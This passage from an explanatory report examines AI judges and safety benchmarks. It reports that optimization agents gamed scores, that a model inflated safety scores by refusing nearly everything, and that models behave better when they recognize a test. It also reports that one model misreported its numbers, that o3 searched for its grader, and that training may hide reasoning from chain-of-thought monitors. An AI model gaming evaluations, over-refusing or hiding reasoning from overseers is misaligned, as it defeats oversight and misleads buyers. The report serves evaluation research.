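Arena-Hard and the reference judge both scored general quality, not safety. But a trick that starts with a refusal would work even better on a safety judge, since a system can get AILuminate's top grade by refusing everything.

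### Safety gains that carried over

In August 2026, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program reached a much more encouraging result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would raise small models' scores on safety benchmarks. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, saw its scores and repeated the process for up to two days.

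For each kind of failure, three to five benchmarks counted towards the score. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement a method achieved on each one:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on each of three benchmarks gets 60 percent, while one that closes 90, 90 and 0 percent gets zero, even though its ordinary average is the same. An agent therefore couldn't make up for one neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others.

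The researchers never showed the agents the test items or told them about one further benchmark. The leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. In Petri audits, models trained with the selected methods behaved better than untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also improved models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

This is good evidence that optimizing for a safety score can make a system safer, but the benefit may shrink as the score keeps improving. The researchers audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard for each of two failures. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with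 a middling method and to 2.1 with the winner. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore added little or nothing that the audit could detect. Chen and colleagues point out that four methods are too few to show whether the gains had really stopped.

The winning methods for all ten failures also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten, which the safety scores didn't show. The methods still passed the study's check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more.

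The agents also did some tailoring themselves. They were asked only to raise the score, but a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran the same method to try to get a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported.

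### Why did the two studies disagree?

The best evidence is an additional experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents optimized for a single benchmark. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9 percent of the gap on its benchmark. On two benchmarks it never saw, its winning method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and their improvements didn't carry over to other benchmarks either. The agents found what suited the one score they were optimizing, much as the Llama model had done.

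Refusing requests was an easy way to do this. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95.2 percent of the gap, compared with 43.1 percent for methods that passed. In the worst case, a model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. This kind of check would also have caught the Llama model that refused to write an essay about good habits.

The strength of the optimization also differed. A full run by Liu and colleagues used more than a million scored answers, and each one directly adjusted the model. The agents in the Anthropic study received about 150 overall scores for each failure and used them to choose between methods. Most of those methods trained a model on its own answers, sorted by fixed rules, so the judges' scores did not directly adjust the model. The agents may have stopped closer to the peak of the 2022 curve. The flattening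 on deception fits this explanation, but with so few data points it fits others too.

Some benchmarks in the Anthropic study also used fixed rules instead of a judge, such as checking an answer against a known one. Self-praise doesn't raise an answer's score under such rules. But the Petri results depended on an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Liu and colleagues showed that a held-out AI judge can be badly wrong. They discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

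No experiment has varied all of these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each one mattered. Only the number of measures has been tested directly, and it made a large difference.

### Systems that recognize a test

Training can also make a system behave well only when it is being tested, which resembles cloaking except that nobody planned it. Suppose a developer trains a system on staged scenarios, such as one that gives an AI agent the chance to blackmail an executive, and rewards good behaviour. If every training scenario looks staged, a system that behaves well only when a situation looks staged gets the same reward as one that always behaves well.

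A small test from November 2026 suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut built in as a trap. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

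The test took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The trap was obvious even without the extra sentence, so the model may have suspected a test in some of those runs too, which would make 34 percent too low an estimate of how it behaves unobserved. On a broader set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, so it may have become better at spotting traps without becoming much more honest.

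When peralice first read the runs that an AI grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, because Fable 5.2's account of its own work sounded so honest. The code showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers it used.

People disagree about where evaluation awareness comes from. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in 2025 that Anthropic had raised it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by training the model on scenarios that resembled alignment tests. Hobbhahn (2025) likewise said in a November talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that it seemed to come mostly from the alignment stage of training. Anthropic's findings are compatible with this. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the company said the model's internal recognition of tests had grown during training and affected some of its behaviour.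 When researchers suppressed that recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognizing the test, though much of it evidently didn't.

Training on test-like scenarios can't be the whole explanation. Hobbhahn quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, which found that awareness of being tested rose to a similar level under a different training procedure. In March 2026 OpenAI described a training run for o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment scenarios. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in a test still rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The model also started to reason about how its work would be graded, and sometimes searched the files for the grading program. OpenAI suggests that such reasoning is broadly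 useful for earning rewards. A developer could therefore remove every safety scenario from training and still produce a system that recognizes safety tests.

The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that special training cut scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, by a factor of 30 in o3 and o4-mini. But the models also became more aware of their situation during that training. Hobbhahn describes experiments in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert behaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they inserted them. Part of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore come from the models' awareness of being tested, and nobody has worked out how much.

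Developers could publish estimates of this effect, but apparently they don't always. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model's internal state suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The report includes little information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, which a buyer reading the audit score needs to know.

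### Train on a measure or hold it back?

A developer with a good test for unsafe behaviour can train the system to pass it or hold the test back to check the result. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott argues for holding it back with a story about Bob, who wants to find a French speaker. Bob could probably find one by asking passers-by to translate a phrase, because few other people can do it on the spot. Instead, he puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French. The first passer-by looks up the sentence with ChatGPT and takes the money. Because Bob announced the test and offered a reward, passing it is no longer good evidence that someone speaks French.

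Bayes' rule shows what is at stake:

odds of being safe after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of safe systems ÷ pass rate of unsafe systems)

Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a safe system, and that safe systems pass the test 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 30 percent. Passing triples the odds that a system is safe from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75 percent chance. The developer has to discard the four runs in ten that fail.

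Now suppose the developer trains on the test, so that every system passes and passing no longer helps distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. If the training also raises the share of safe systems from 50 to 80 percent, the developer is better off than before. If it raises the share only to 60 percent, the developer would have done better to hold the test back. The test scores are perfect in both cases, so they can't show which one happened. A poor test is also of little use as a check. MacDermott considers an objection in which only 1 percent of systems are aligned to begin with and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass. A system that passes then has just a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

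*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues the opposing case, that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, and points out that current models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. The August 2026 results support this, since the agents worked with imperfect benchmarks and the models still improved on tests they had never seen. Refusing to train on any measure of safety would also leave a developer with no obvious way to make a system safer.

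The disagreement is sharpest over measures based on a model's reasoning. A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, sometimes reveals that it is thinking about the grader. OpenAI warns that penalizing such thoughts may only teach a model to avoid detection. In one of its tests, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between an early version of o3 and the released one, and written thoughts about oversight and grading fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only learned to leave its other reasons out of the text. Training on the answers users will see is safer, because users benefit from a better answer whatever caused the improvement.

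A developer can also decide to keep a measure out of training and fail to do so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, although Anthropic had meant to keep them out. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time, though Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed it.

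A developer with several measures can train on some and save others. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents optimized for one set of benchmarks, the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose between the leading methods, and only Petri had no influence on the choice.

In a further experiment, though, Petri was the target. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72 percent, which is striking for some 2,400 training examples. This score is weaker evidence of safety than the earlier audits, because this time the agent had been trying to raise it.

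Each developer decides separately how to use a shared judge. One company may train on Petri while another saves it for a final check, and a buyer comparing their Petri scores can't see the difference unless both companies disclose how they used it.

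## Does a judge stay accurate once the systems it grades have adopted it?

Research on search engines suggests that a judge becomes less accurate once the systems it grades use it themselves, although those systems often improve too. For several years, builders of search and question-answering systems have included AI judges in systems that similar judges later grade. These judges assess relevance (whether a passage answers a query) and sourcing (whether a cited document supports a sentence). Nobody appears to have run the same tests on a safety judge.

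Most of the evidence comes from TREC, a yearly series of contests for search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams test their systems on the same queries, and NIST's assessors grade a sample of the results. Researchers can then compare a judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking based on human grades.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

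tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose human graders rank five systems A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a judge ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two (A and B, D and E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated ones average 0. The share of pairs that the judge puts in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2, which is 20 percent here.

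A few very weak systems can inflate a judge's tau, because almost any judge will rank them below every stronger system. Tau also measures only the order of the systems, so a judge that gave every system double its correct score would still have a tau of 1.

### UMBRELA as judge and as component

UMBRELA is a free tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced it as an open reproduction of the relevance assessor behind Microsoft's Bing and a cheaper alternative to human assessors. Later that year, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* ranked 75 TREC systems using UMBRELA's grades and compared the result with the ranking from human grades. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.89, and the study concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading for ranking systems.

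Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Using the same data, they simulated every team adopting the judge. They used UMBRELA's grades to re-sort the passages each system had found, then scored the systems with those same grades.

| Systems compared | Tau with human graders, original systems | Tau after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
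| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | About 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

The fall from 0.89 to 0.63 overstates the effect a little, because only the first figure includes the 15 weakest systems. For the same 60 systems, tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, so the judge put 18 percent of pairs in the wrong order instead of 8 percent. The judge already ranked the top 20 poorly, and adoption made it only slightly worse. The −0.40 for the top five means that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order, but a judge that ranked five systems at random would do at least this badly about 24 percent of the time, and people had graded only 27 queries.

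The scores changed much more. Clarke and Dietz used NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. After re-sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The narrow range of scores probably explains part of the fall in tau, because systems that all sort their results the same way are more alike and harder to tell apart, even for human graders. Their similarity doesn't explain why the judge rated moderately good systems as nearly perfect.

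Human graders also found that re-sorting made most systems better. Clarke's team submitted two entries to the contest that show both effects. One re-sorted the contest's baseline results with an AI judge, which moved them from 9th to 4th place with human graders and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. The team designed the other to exploit automatic grading, and it came 5th with UMBRELA but 28th with human graders. Both entries used an AI judge to order passages, so a tester who knew only that a system contained a judge couldn't have told whether it improved the results or exploited the grading.

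A judge can make many mistakes about individual passages and still rank systems well, as long as the mistakes affect all systems about equally and average out. At TREC 2025, the best automatic relevance labels in one task agreed with human ones in only 30 to 34 percent of comparisons, but rankings of whole systems agreed closely. The mistakes stop averaging out when a system sorts passages by the judge's grades, because it moves the passages the judge overrates to the top, where they count most.

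### Real systems since the simulation

Clarke and Dietz predicted that agreement would get worse as builders adopted judges in more refined ways. The official results so far don't clearly show this. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which models write answers from documents they have looked up. A group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the search results. The paper found the group a reliable substitute for human grading when ranking whole systems, based on the 22 requests that people had also graded.

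The judges and the human assessors picked the same ten best search systems and the same top two. Within the top ten, they disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.51, compared with 0.38 in the simulation. All 11 disagreements were between systems in third to ninth place, whose human scores were within 0.03 of each other. Upadhyay and colleagues classify five of the ten systems as having a text-generating model in the search process, but using a language model is a much weaker form of adoption than sorting results by the judge's own grades.

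A contest entry has now used UMBRELA itself to choose its documents. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry, which gave UMBRELA grades at least half the weight in its initial ranking and submitted only documents that one of its two UMBRELA judges had graded as relevant. The official evaluation also used UMBRELA grades, but only 45.5 percent of the submitted documents counted as relevant. UMBRELA's grades depend on the model that runs it. In the team's tests, one of its judges, a Ministral model, graded 75.9 percent of a set of documents as relevant, while GPT-5.5 graded 49.4 percent as relevant. A builder who copies a judge's instructions therefore benefits much less than the simulated systems did, because those systems had the judge's actual grades.

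### The Crucible experiments

In *Insider Knowledge* (January 2026), Dietz, Li and colleagues tested how much each piece of knowledge about a judge helps people who build the systems it grades. Their system, Crucible, writes reports with citations. It predicts which questions a good report should answer, finds passages that answer them and turns those passages into sentences.

The judge, AutoARGUE, uses a language model to compare each sentence with an answer key. Human assessors wrote the key without AI help, listing 10 to 20 questions and answers per request. AutoARGUE also checks whether the cited document supports the sentence. Crucible and AutoARGUE both ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The test set had only 19 requests.

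Knowing the evaluation framework seemed to help designers get higher scores. Crucible, designed with AutoARGUE in mind, scored 16 to 100 percent higher, depending on the measure, than Ginger, a similar system designed for a different test. This is weak evidence, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

Crucible provided a cleaner test of the effect of knowing the judge's prompts. It ran each candidate sentence through AutoARGUE's own checks and discarded those that failed. The citation check raised the share of supported citations by 18 to 20 percent. When Crucible also checked that the source passage answered the intended question, the gain was 24 to 33 percent. Checks on the questions raised the number of key facts per sentence by 11 percent in short reports, 33 percent in medium ones and 140 percent in long ones, and raised the share of relevant sentences by 3 to 7 percent.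 The reports usually covered less of the answer key, since discarding sentences can't add facts, but some short reports covered more because the remaining sentences made better use of the space.

The answer key helped Crucible the most. When Crucible used the real key instead of guessing the questions, its coverage of the key rose by 44 to 59 percent. With both the key and the prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. Crucible also guessed some of the key's questions without seeing the key, which matters for tests that rely on keeping it secret.

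Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements. The scores may be accurate for those 19 reports, because a report written from the answer key probably contains the facts the assessors wanted. But they can't predict how the system will do on a request without the key. Access to the prompts creates a different problem, since a system that filters its sentences through the judge's checks will keep the bad sentences that the judge approves.

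Human grading could show how many such sentences remained, but the main experiments didn't include any human grading. The researchers themselves compared two reports for one request and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. One researcher found the citations in the filtered report more trustworthy.

### Human grades for the citations

The researchers also entered versions of Crucible in TREC 2025. In one task, the citation filter raised AutoARGUE's score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a related task, with different requests and documents, human graders gave filtered versions 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues took the contrast as a sign that they had exposed a weakness in the judge. But *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, by Dietz, Li and colleagues, acknowledges that nobody graded an unfiltered version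 by hand in the related task, so the human scores can't show whether the filter made the citations better or worse.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney et al., 2026), published in February, allows a better comparison because it includes mostly human grades for the task that AutoARGUE had scored. In its official results, AutoARGUE gave most of the filtered versions 0.92 to 0.96, a little lower than the earlier figures. The table shows two versions that differ mainly in whether they used the judge's citation check.

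| Version of Crucible | Citation support, AutoARGUE | Citation support, mostly human |
|---|---|---|
| Without the judge's check | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| With the judge's check | 0.946 | 0.541 |

The filter raised the AutoARGUE score by 0.119 but the mostly human score by only 0.054, so a little less than half of the gain was real. The gap between the two scores grew from 0.34 to 0.41, so most of it existed before Crucible adopted the judge. AutoARGUE also gave other teams higher scores than the mostly human grading did. For example, one system from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland scored 0.837 with AutoARGUE and 0.505 with the mostly human grading.

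The filtered versions of Crucible also took the top four places for citation support in the mostly human grading, so the judge was right to rank them highly. Across all the systems, tau for citation support was 0.66. These figures are less reliable because an error in assigning the work led GPT-5 Mini to supply about a third of the "human" citation labels. GPT-5 Mini also graded strictly, which may explain some of the difference from AutoARGUE.

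### Dietz's feedback loop

Laura Dietz, a co-author of both the UMBRELA critique and the Crucible study, has turned these findings into a general argument. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a loop with four steps:

1. Researchers validate a judge by comparing it with human graders on the systems that exist at the time.
2. Builders adopt the judge as a component, because it improves their systems.
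3. The systems on the leaderboard increasingly share the judge's view of what is good.
4. The validation no longer applies, because it covered a different population of systems, and the leaderboard may promote worse ones.

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* uses BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, to illustrate the problem. If testers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search engine.

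Researchers often assume that a judge validated on past systems will stay accurate on future ones. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), for example, offers a judge for scoring future systems after checking it against human rankings of past ones. It cites tau values of about 0.73 to 0.90 for similar judges. High values like these are evidence only about the systems that were tested, which don't include those whose builders adopt the judge later.

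Dietz also argues that builders can adopt several judges as easily as one, and that testers need fresh human grades in every cycle.

The last step is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The simulation gave every system the judge's exact grades, and the official TREC 2025 rankings held up well. Some evidence also suggests that a judge can grade a closely related system fairly. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in the source material that models used to write answers, then had judges check the answers against the originals. Judges built on the same model as the graded system did not broadly miss its errors. However, that experiment did not optimize any system against the judge, and the loop depends on such optimization.

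### Does the loop apply to safety judges?

Safety judges have performed unevenly in validation. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard caught nearly all the harmful answers in their original form, but ShieldGemma missed half. A judge like ShieldGemma is therefore unreliable for buyers even before any developer adopts it.

Builders do adopt safety judges. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a training set-up that takes its safety reward directly from a guard model:

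reward = P(safe) ÷ (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

Here P is the probability the guard assigns to each verdict. If it puts 0.72 on "safe" and 0.08 on "unsafe", the reward is 0.9. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a safety scorer designed for use during training. It accepts different written safety rules and gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, which lets training distinguish a borderline violation from a severe one. The August 2026 study of automated alignment research found that optimizing for several safety benchmarks can produce real improvement, so developers have a legitimate reason to optimize for them.

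Developers rarely publish which judges they trained on, so it is hard to tell whether the population of graded systems has changed. Even limited adoption could affect rankings. In the UMBRELA simulation, every system got the same boost, but a lone adopter moves past competitors that get none. This happened with the entry that ranked 5th when the judge graded it and 28th when people did. Rankings might therefore be least reliable when about half the developers have adopted the judge.

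No study has directly tested whether a safety judge's validation stops holding once the systems it grades have adopted it. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' model, which earned high scores by praising its own refusals. Safety judges may lose accuracy faster than UMBRELA did, because training can produce kinds of answers that were in nobody's validation set, while re-sorting search results can only reorder existing passages. Or they may lose it more slowly, because a reward used in training influences answers less directly than sorting by a judge's grades influences a list of results.

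A safety judge needs to measure how often each system is unsafe, as well as rank the systems correctly. Suppose five chatbots give unsafe answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent of the time, and after adoption the judge misses half of those answers from each. The measured rates would then range from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. The ranking would still be perfect, with a tau of 1, but a hospital that accepts any chatbot below 2 percent would approve three of them, though only one is actually below that limit. For safety judges, the twelve inflated search scores are therefore a more relevant warning than the fall in tau.

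### An experiment on a safety judge

For a direct test, researchers could make three versions of each of 20 chatbots from different developers. They would leave one version unchanged, train another on judge A's scores, and train the third in the same way on the scores of judge B, which comes from a different company. All 60 versions would answer the same new prompts. Human experts who don't know which version wrote each answer would then grade a random sample of the answers judge A passed and another of those it flagged.

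The versions trained on judge B are a control. Any successful safety training tends to remove the obvious failures first, which leaves harder cases for every judge, so judge A might become less accurate even on systems that had never used it. If judge A undercounted unsafe answers by more in the versions trained on it than in those trained on judge B, adoption would be the likely cause of the difference.

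A large tester could afford the human grading. Suppose that among the answers judge A passes, 4 percent of those from its own group are unsafe, compared with 2 percent of those from judge B's group. Grading about 1,140 of the passed answers from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The real number would be higher because answers from one chatbot tend to resemble each other. Ranking the chatbots individually would take many more.

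With enough grades, the researchers could also calculate tau for mixed leaderboards, in which none, a quarter, half or all of the chatbots had trained on judge A. If judge A's ranking and its estimate of how often chatbots were unsafe were both as accurate for the chatbots trained on it as for those trained on judge B, the last step of Dietz's loop would not hold for safety judges, at least at that strength of training.

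## Does keeping the judge or its tests secret help?

A developer can't train a system on a judge it can't run or on prompts it has never seen, so secrecy is a defence against tailoring systems to the test. How well it works depends on what the tester hides.

| What the tester hides | What this makes harder | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Training on the prompts, or preparing answers to them | Train on similar prompts, or tailor to the rubric or the judge |
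| Rubric | Meeting the wording without the substance, as with a disclaimer | Guess the criteria |
| Judge model | Training on its verdicts, searching for its blind spots, copying it as a filter | Practise on a similar model |
| Scores | Finding out by trial which changes pay | Work from whatever else is public |

AILuminate, for example, hides its official prompts and its evaluators but publishes its rubric.

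Test items are hard to keep hidden because the tester has to send them to the system, which usually runs on the developer's computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that prompts may accidentally end up in later training even when a contract forbids the developer to keep them.

Scores also reveal information about the judge and its tests. A developer could submit two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they add disclaimers to medical answers. If the version with disclaimers scores higher, the developer has learned something about the rubric or the judge without seeing either. A tester can slow this down by publishing less detailed scores. An exact count of violations among 12,000 answers can convey up to 13.6 bits of information, while one of five grades can convey at most 2.3. But less detailed scores also make it harder for buyers to compare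 two chatbots with the same grade.

### A game between a tester and a developer

The best argument for hidden tests comes from *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. They ask how a tester can get a developer to work on problems the tester doesn't know about. This matters for safety because developers often have internal tests that outsiders lack.

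Their game has three steps. First, the tester announces how it will choose tasks, which can be single prompts or whole benchmarks, and how it will calculate the score. The developer then builds a system, knowing the procedure but not necessarily which tasks will come up. Finally, the tester runs the test and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, while the tester wants good performance on every task that matters to society, weighted by how much each matters.

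If the tester publishes a fixed list of tasks, a developer who works on anything else spends money without raising its score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out some tasks. Adding tasks to the list helps with those tasks, but the developer still has no reason to work on the ones left out.

Now suppose the tester draws one task at random from a private collection. The developer does best by maximizing

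expected score = sum over all tasks of (chance of being drawn × performance on the task)

The chances in this formula are the developer's own estimates, so a developer who suspects that the collection covers eating disorders will work on that topic even if the tester has never thought of it.

For example, suppose medical advice, violent crime and eating disorders matter equally, but the tester has tests for only the first two. A system's score on each subject is the square root of the share of effort its developer puts into that subject, so returns diminish. If the tests are published, the developer splits its effort evenly between the first two subjects and scores 0.71 on each and 0 on eating disorders, for an average of 0.47. If the tests are hidden and the developer thinks all three subjects are equally likely to come up, it divides its effort evenly among them and scores 0.58 on each.

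The gain depends on what the developer expects. If it gives eating disorders only a 10 percent chance and splits the rest evenly, the average falls to 0.52. Truong and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss:

loss ≤ 4 × B × TV

Here B is the largest difference that any two systems can show on one task, and TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the developer's expectations are from what matters to society. TV runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In the example, B is 1 and TV is 0.23, so the limit is 0.93, while the actual loss is 0.06. The theorem shows that good expectations lead to good results, but its limit is a poor estimate of the loss.

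### How fast the secret leaks

A score based on one random task is too noisy to be much use. If scores vary between tasks with standard deviation σ, averaging over k tasks reduces the standard error to about σ/√k. But a developer who sees which tasks came up also learns more from each round of testing. After t rounds of k tasks, with F possible tasks in all, the leakage term is

kt ÷ (kt + F)

This is the weight the developer gives to past tests rather than to its original expectations. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed per round, the weight is 200/1,200, or 0.17, after 10 rounds and 1,000/2,000, or 0.50, after 50. If only 5 tasks were revealed per round, it would not reach 0.50 until round 200.

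The formula assumes that the developer's original expectations count for as much as F observations, one for each possible task. A developer who trusted those expectations less would learn faster, while one who saw only the total score and not the tasks would learn more slowly.

Learning what is in the tester's collection does harm only if the collection has gaps. The remedy that Truong and colleagues propose is therefore to keep filling them. In each round, the tester looks for a neglected task, with the largest gaps being the likeliest to turn up, and shifts a fraction ρ of the test's weight to that task and others like it. This makes the test a better guide to what matters, so a developer who has learned its contents has better incentives. It also makes old observations go out of date. In the long run, the leakage term settles at

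k ÷ (ρF + k)

With 20 tasks per round and ρ at 0.1, the term settles at 20/120, or 0.17. The developer then never learns more than it would in ten rounds without corrections. If ρ is 0.01, the term settles at 0.67.

The tester can then choose k to balance noise against leakage. Truong and colleagues add the two costs together,

σ²/k + k/(ρF + k)

and find the minimum at

k* = σρF ÷ (√(ρF) − σ)

provided that ρF is greater than σ². For scores between 0 and 1, σ can be at most 0.5. With that value, 1,000 possible tasks and ρ at 0.1, the formula recommends revealing about 5 tasks per round. If the tester corrects gaps four times as fast, it can reveal about 10.

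Five tasks would give a standard error of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large for a buyer comparing two good chatbots. The formula gives such a low number because it weights the squared error and the leakage term equally, and a tester could reasonably weight them differently. A standard error of 0.05 would require 100 tasks per round, and the leakage term would settle at 0.50. The problem is smaller if each task is a whole benchmark and scores vary little between benchmarks.

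Correcting gaps quickly is also hard. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's family of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. They suggest using incident reports to find gaps, and their model of this assumes that users complain more often about worse failures. That seems reasonable for arithmetic errors, but less so for bad medical advice, which users may never notice.

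### What the argument takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the developer expects the hidden test to be broad. A tester can easily undermine that expectation. For example, AILuminate draws its practice prompts from the same pool as its official ones, so developers know what sort of prompts to expect. They then have little reason to work on anything outside the pool, even though the official prompts are hidden.

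Truong and colleagues also assume that a higher score on a task reflects real improvement, so their model doesn't include a judge with blind spots. If one judge grades all 1,000 tasks, a developer who finds a style that the judge wrongly passes can gain on every task where that style is usable, and it hardly matters which tasks the tester draws. Random hidden tests encourage developers to work on more subjects but don't stop developers from exploiting the judge.

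The paper's semi-synthetic experiment shows that the mathematics works on realistic patterns of scores, but it doesn't test either assumption on real developers. The researchers estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. They then simulated a developer dividing a fixed budget among those skills. The tester had a pool of 400 tasks but knew only 90 of them, covering four skills. A simulated developer who knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best result for society under the random hidden test, but not under the published one. Over 200 rounds, leakage made the results worse when the tester never corrected its gaps. When the tester did correct them, the loss peaked and then shrank.

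### Uncertainty as an incentive

Economists have studied a similar problem with workers instead of AI developers. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of making tests unpredictable to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. They also report that after the magazine U.S. News published the weights in its law school rankings, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

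In their model, an employer wants a worker to put similar effort into two jobs. The worker finds one job easier, and only the worker knows which. If both jobs pay the same published rate, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can't fix this by paying more for the harder job, because the employer doesn't know which job that is. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear pay schemes gets both kinds of worker to do both jobs.

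The employer can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which job pays more. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of each. In the simplest version, where only the chosen job pays, the difference in effort is

ln(λ) ÷ (r × β)

where λ is how many times as costly the harder job is, r measures the worker's dislike of risk and β is the rate of pay. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, a moderately cautious worker with r at 2 puts effort of 0.28 into the easier job and 0.08 into the harder one. A very cautious worker with r at 10 chooses 0.18 and 0.14. A worker who doesn't mind risk ignores the harder job, just as with published pay.

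Uncertainty about pay costs the employer money, because cautious workers want to be paid for bearing it. The employer does better to publish how it sets pay when it knows which job each worker finds easier, when workers hardly mind risk, or when it doesn't much need both jobs done.

A shared safety judge meets some of these conditions well. It applies one rule to many developers, whose weak points differ, and buyers want systems that are safe in every category. But developers may not be cautious enough. A start-up that depends on one product would worry about a bad grade, while a large company with many products might accept the risk.

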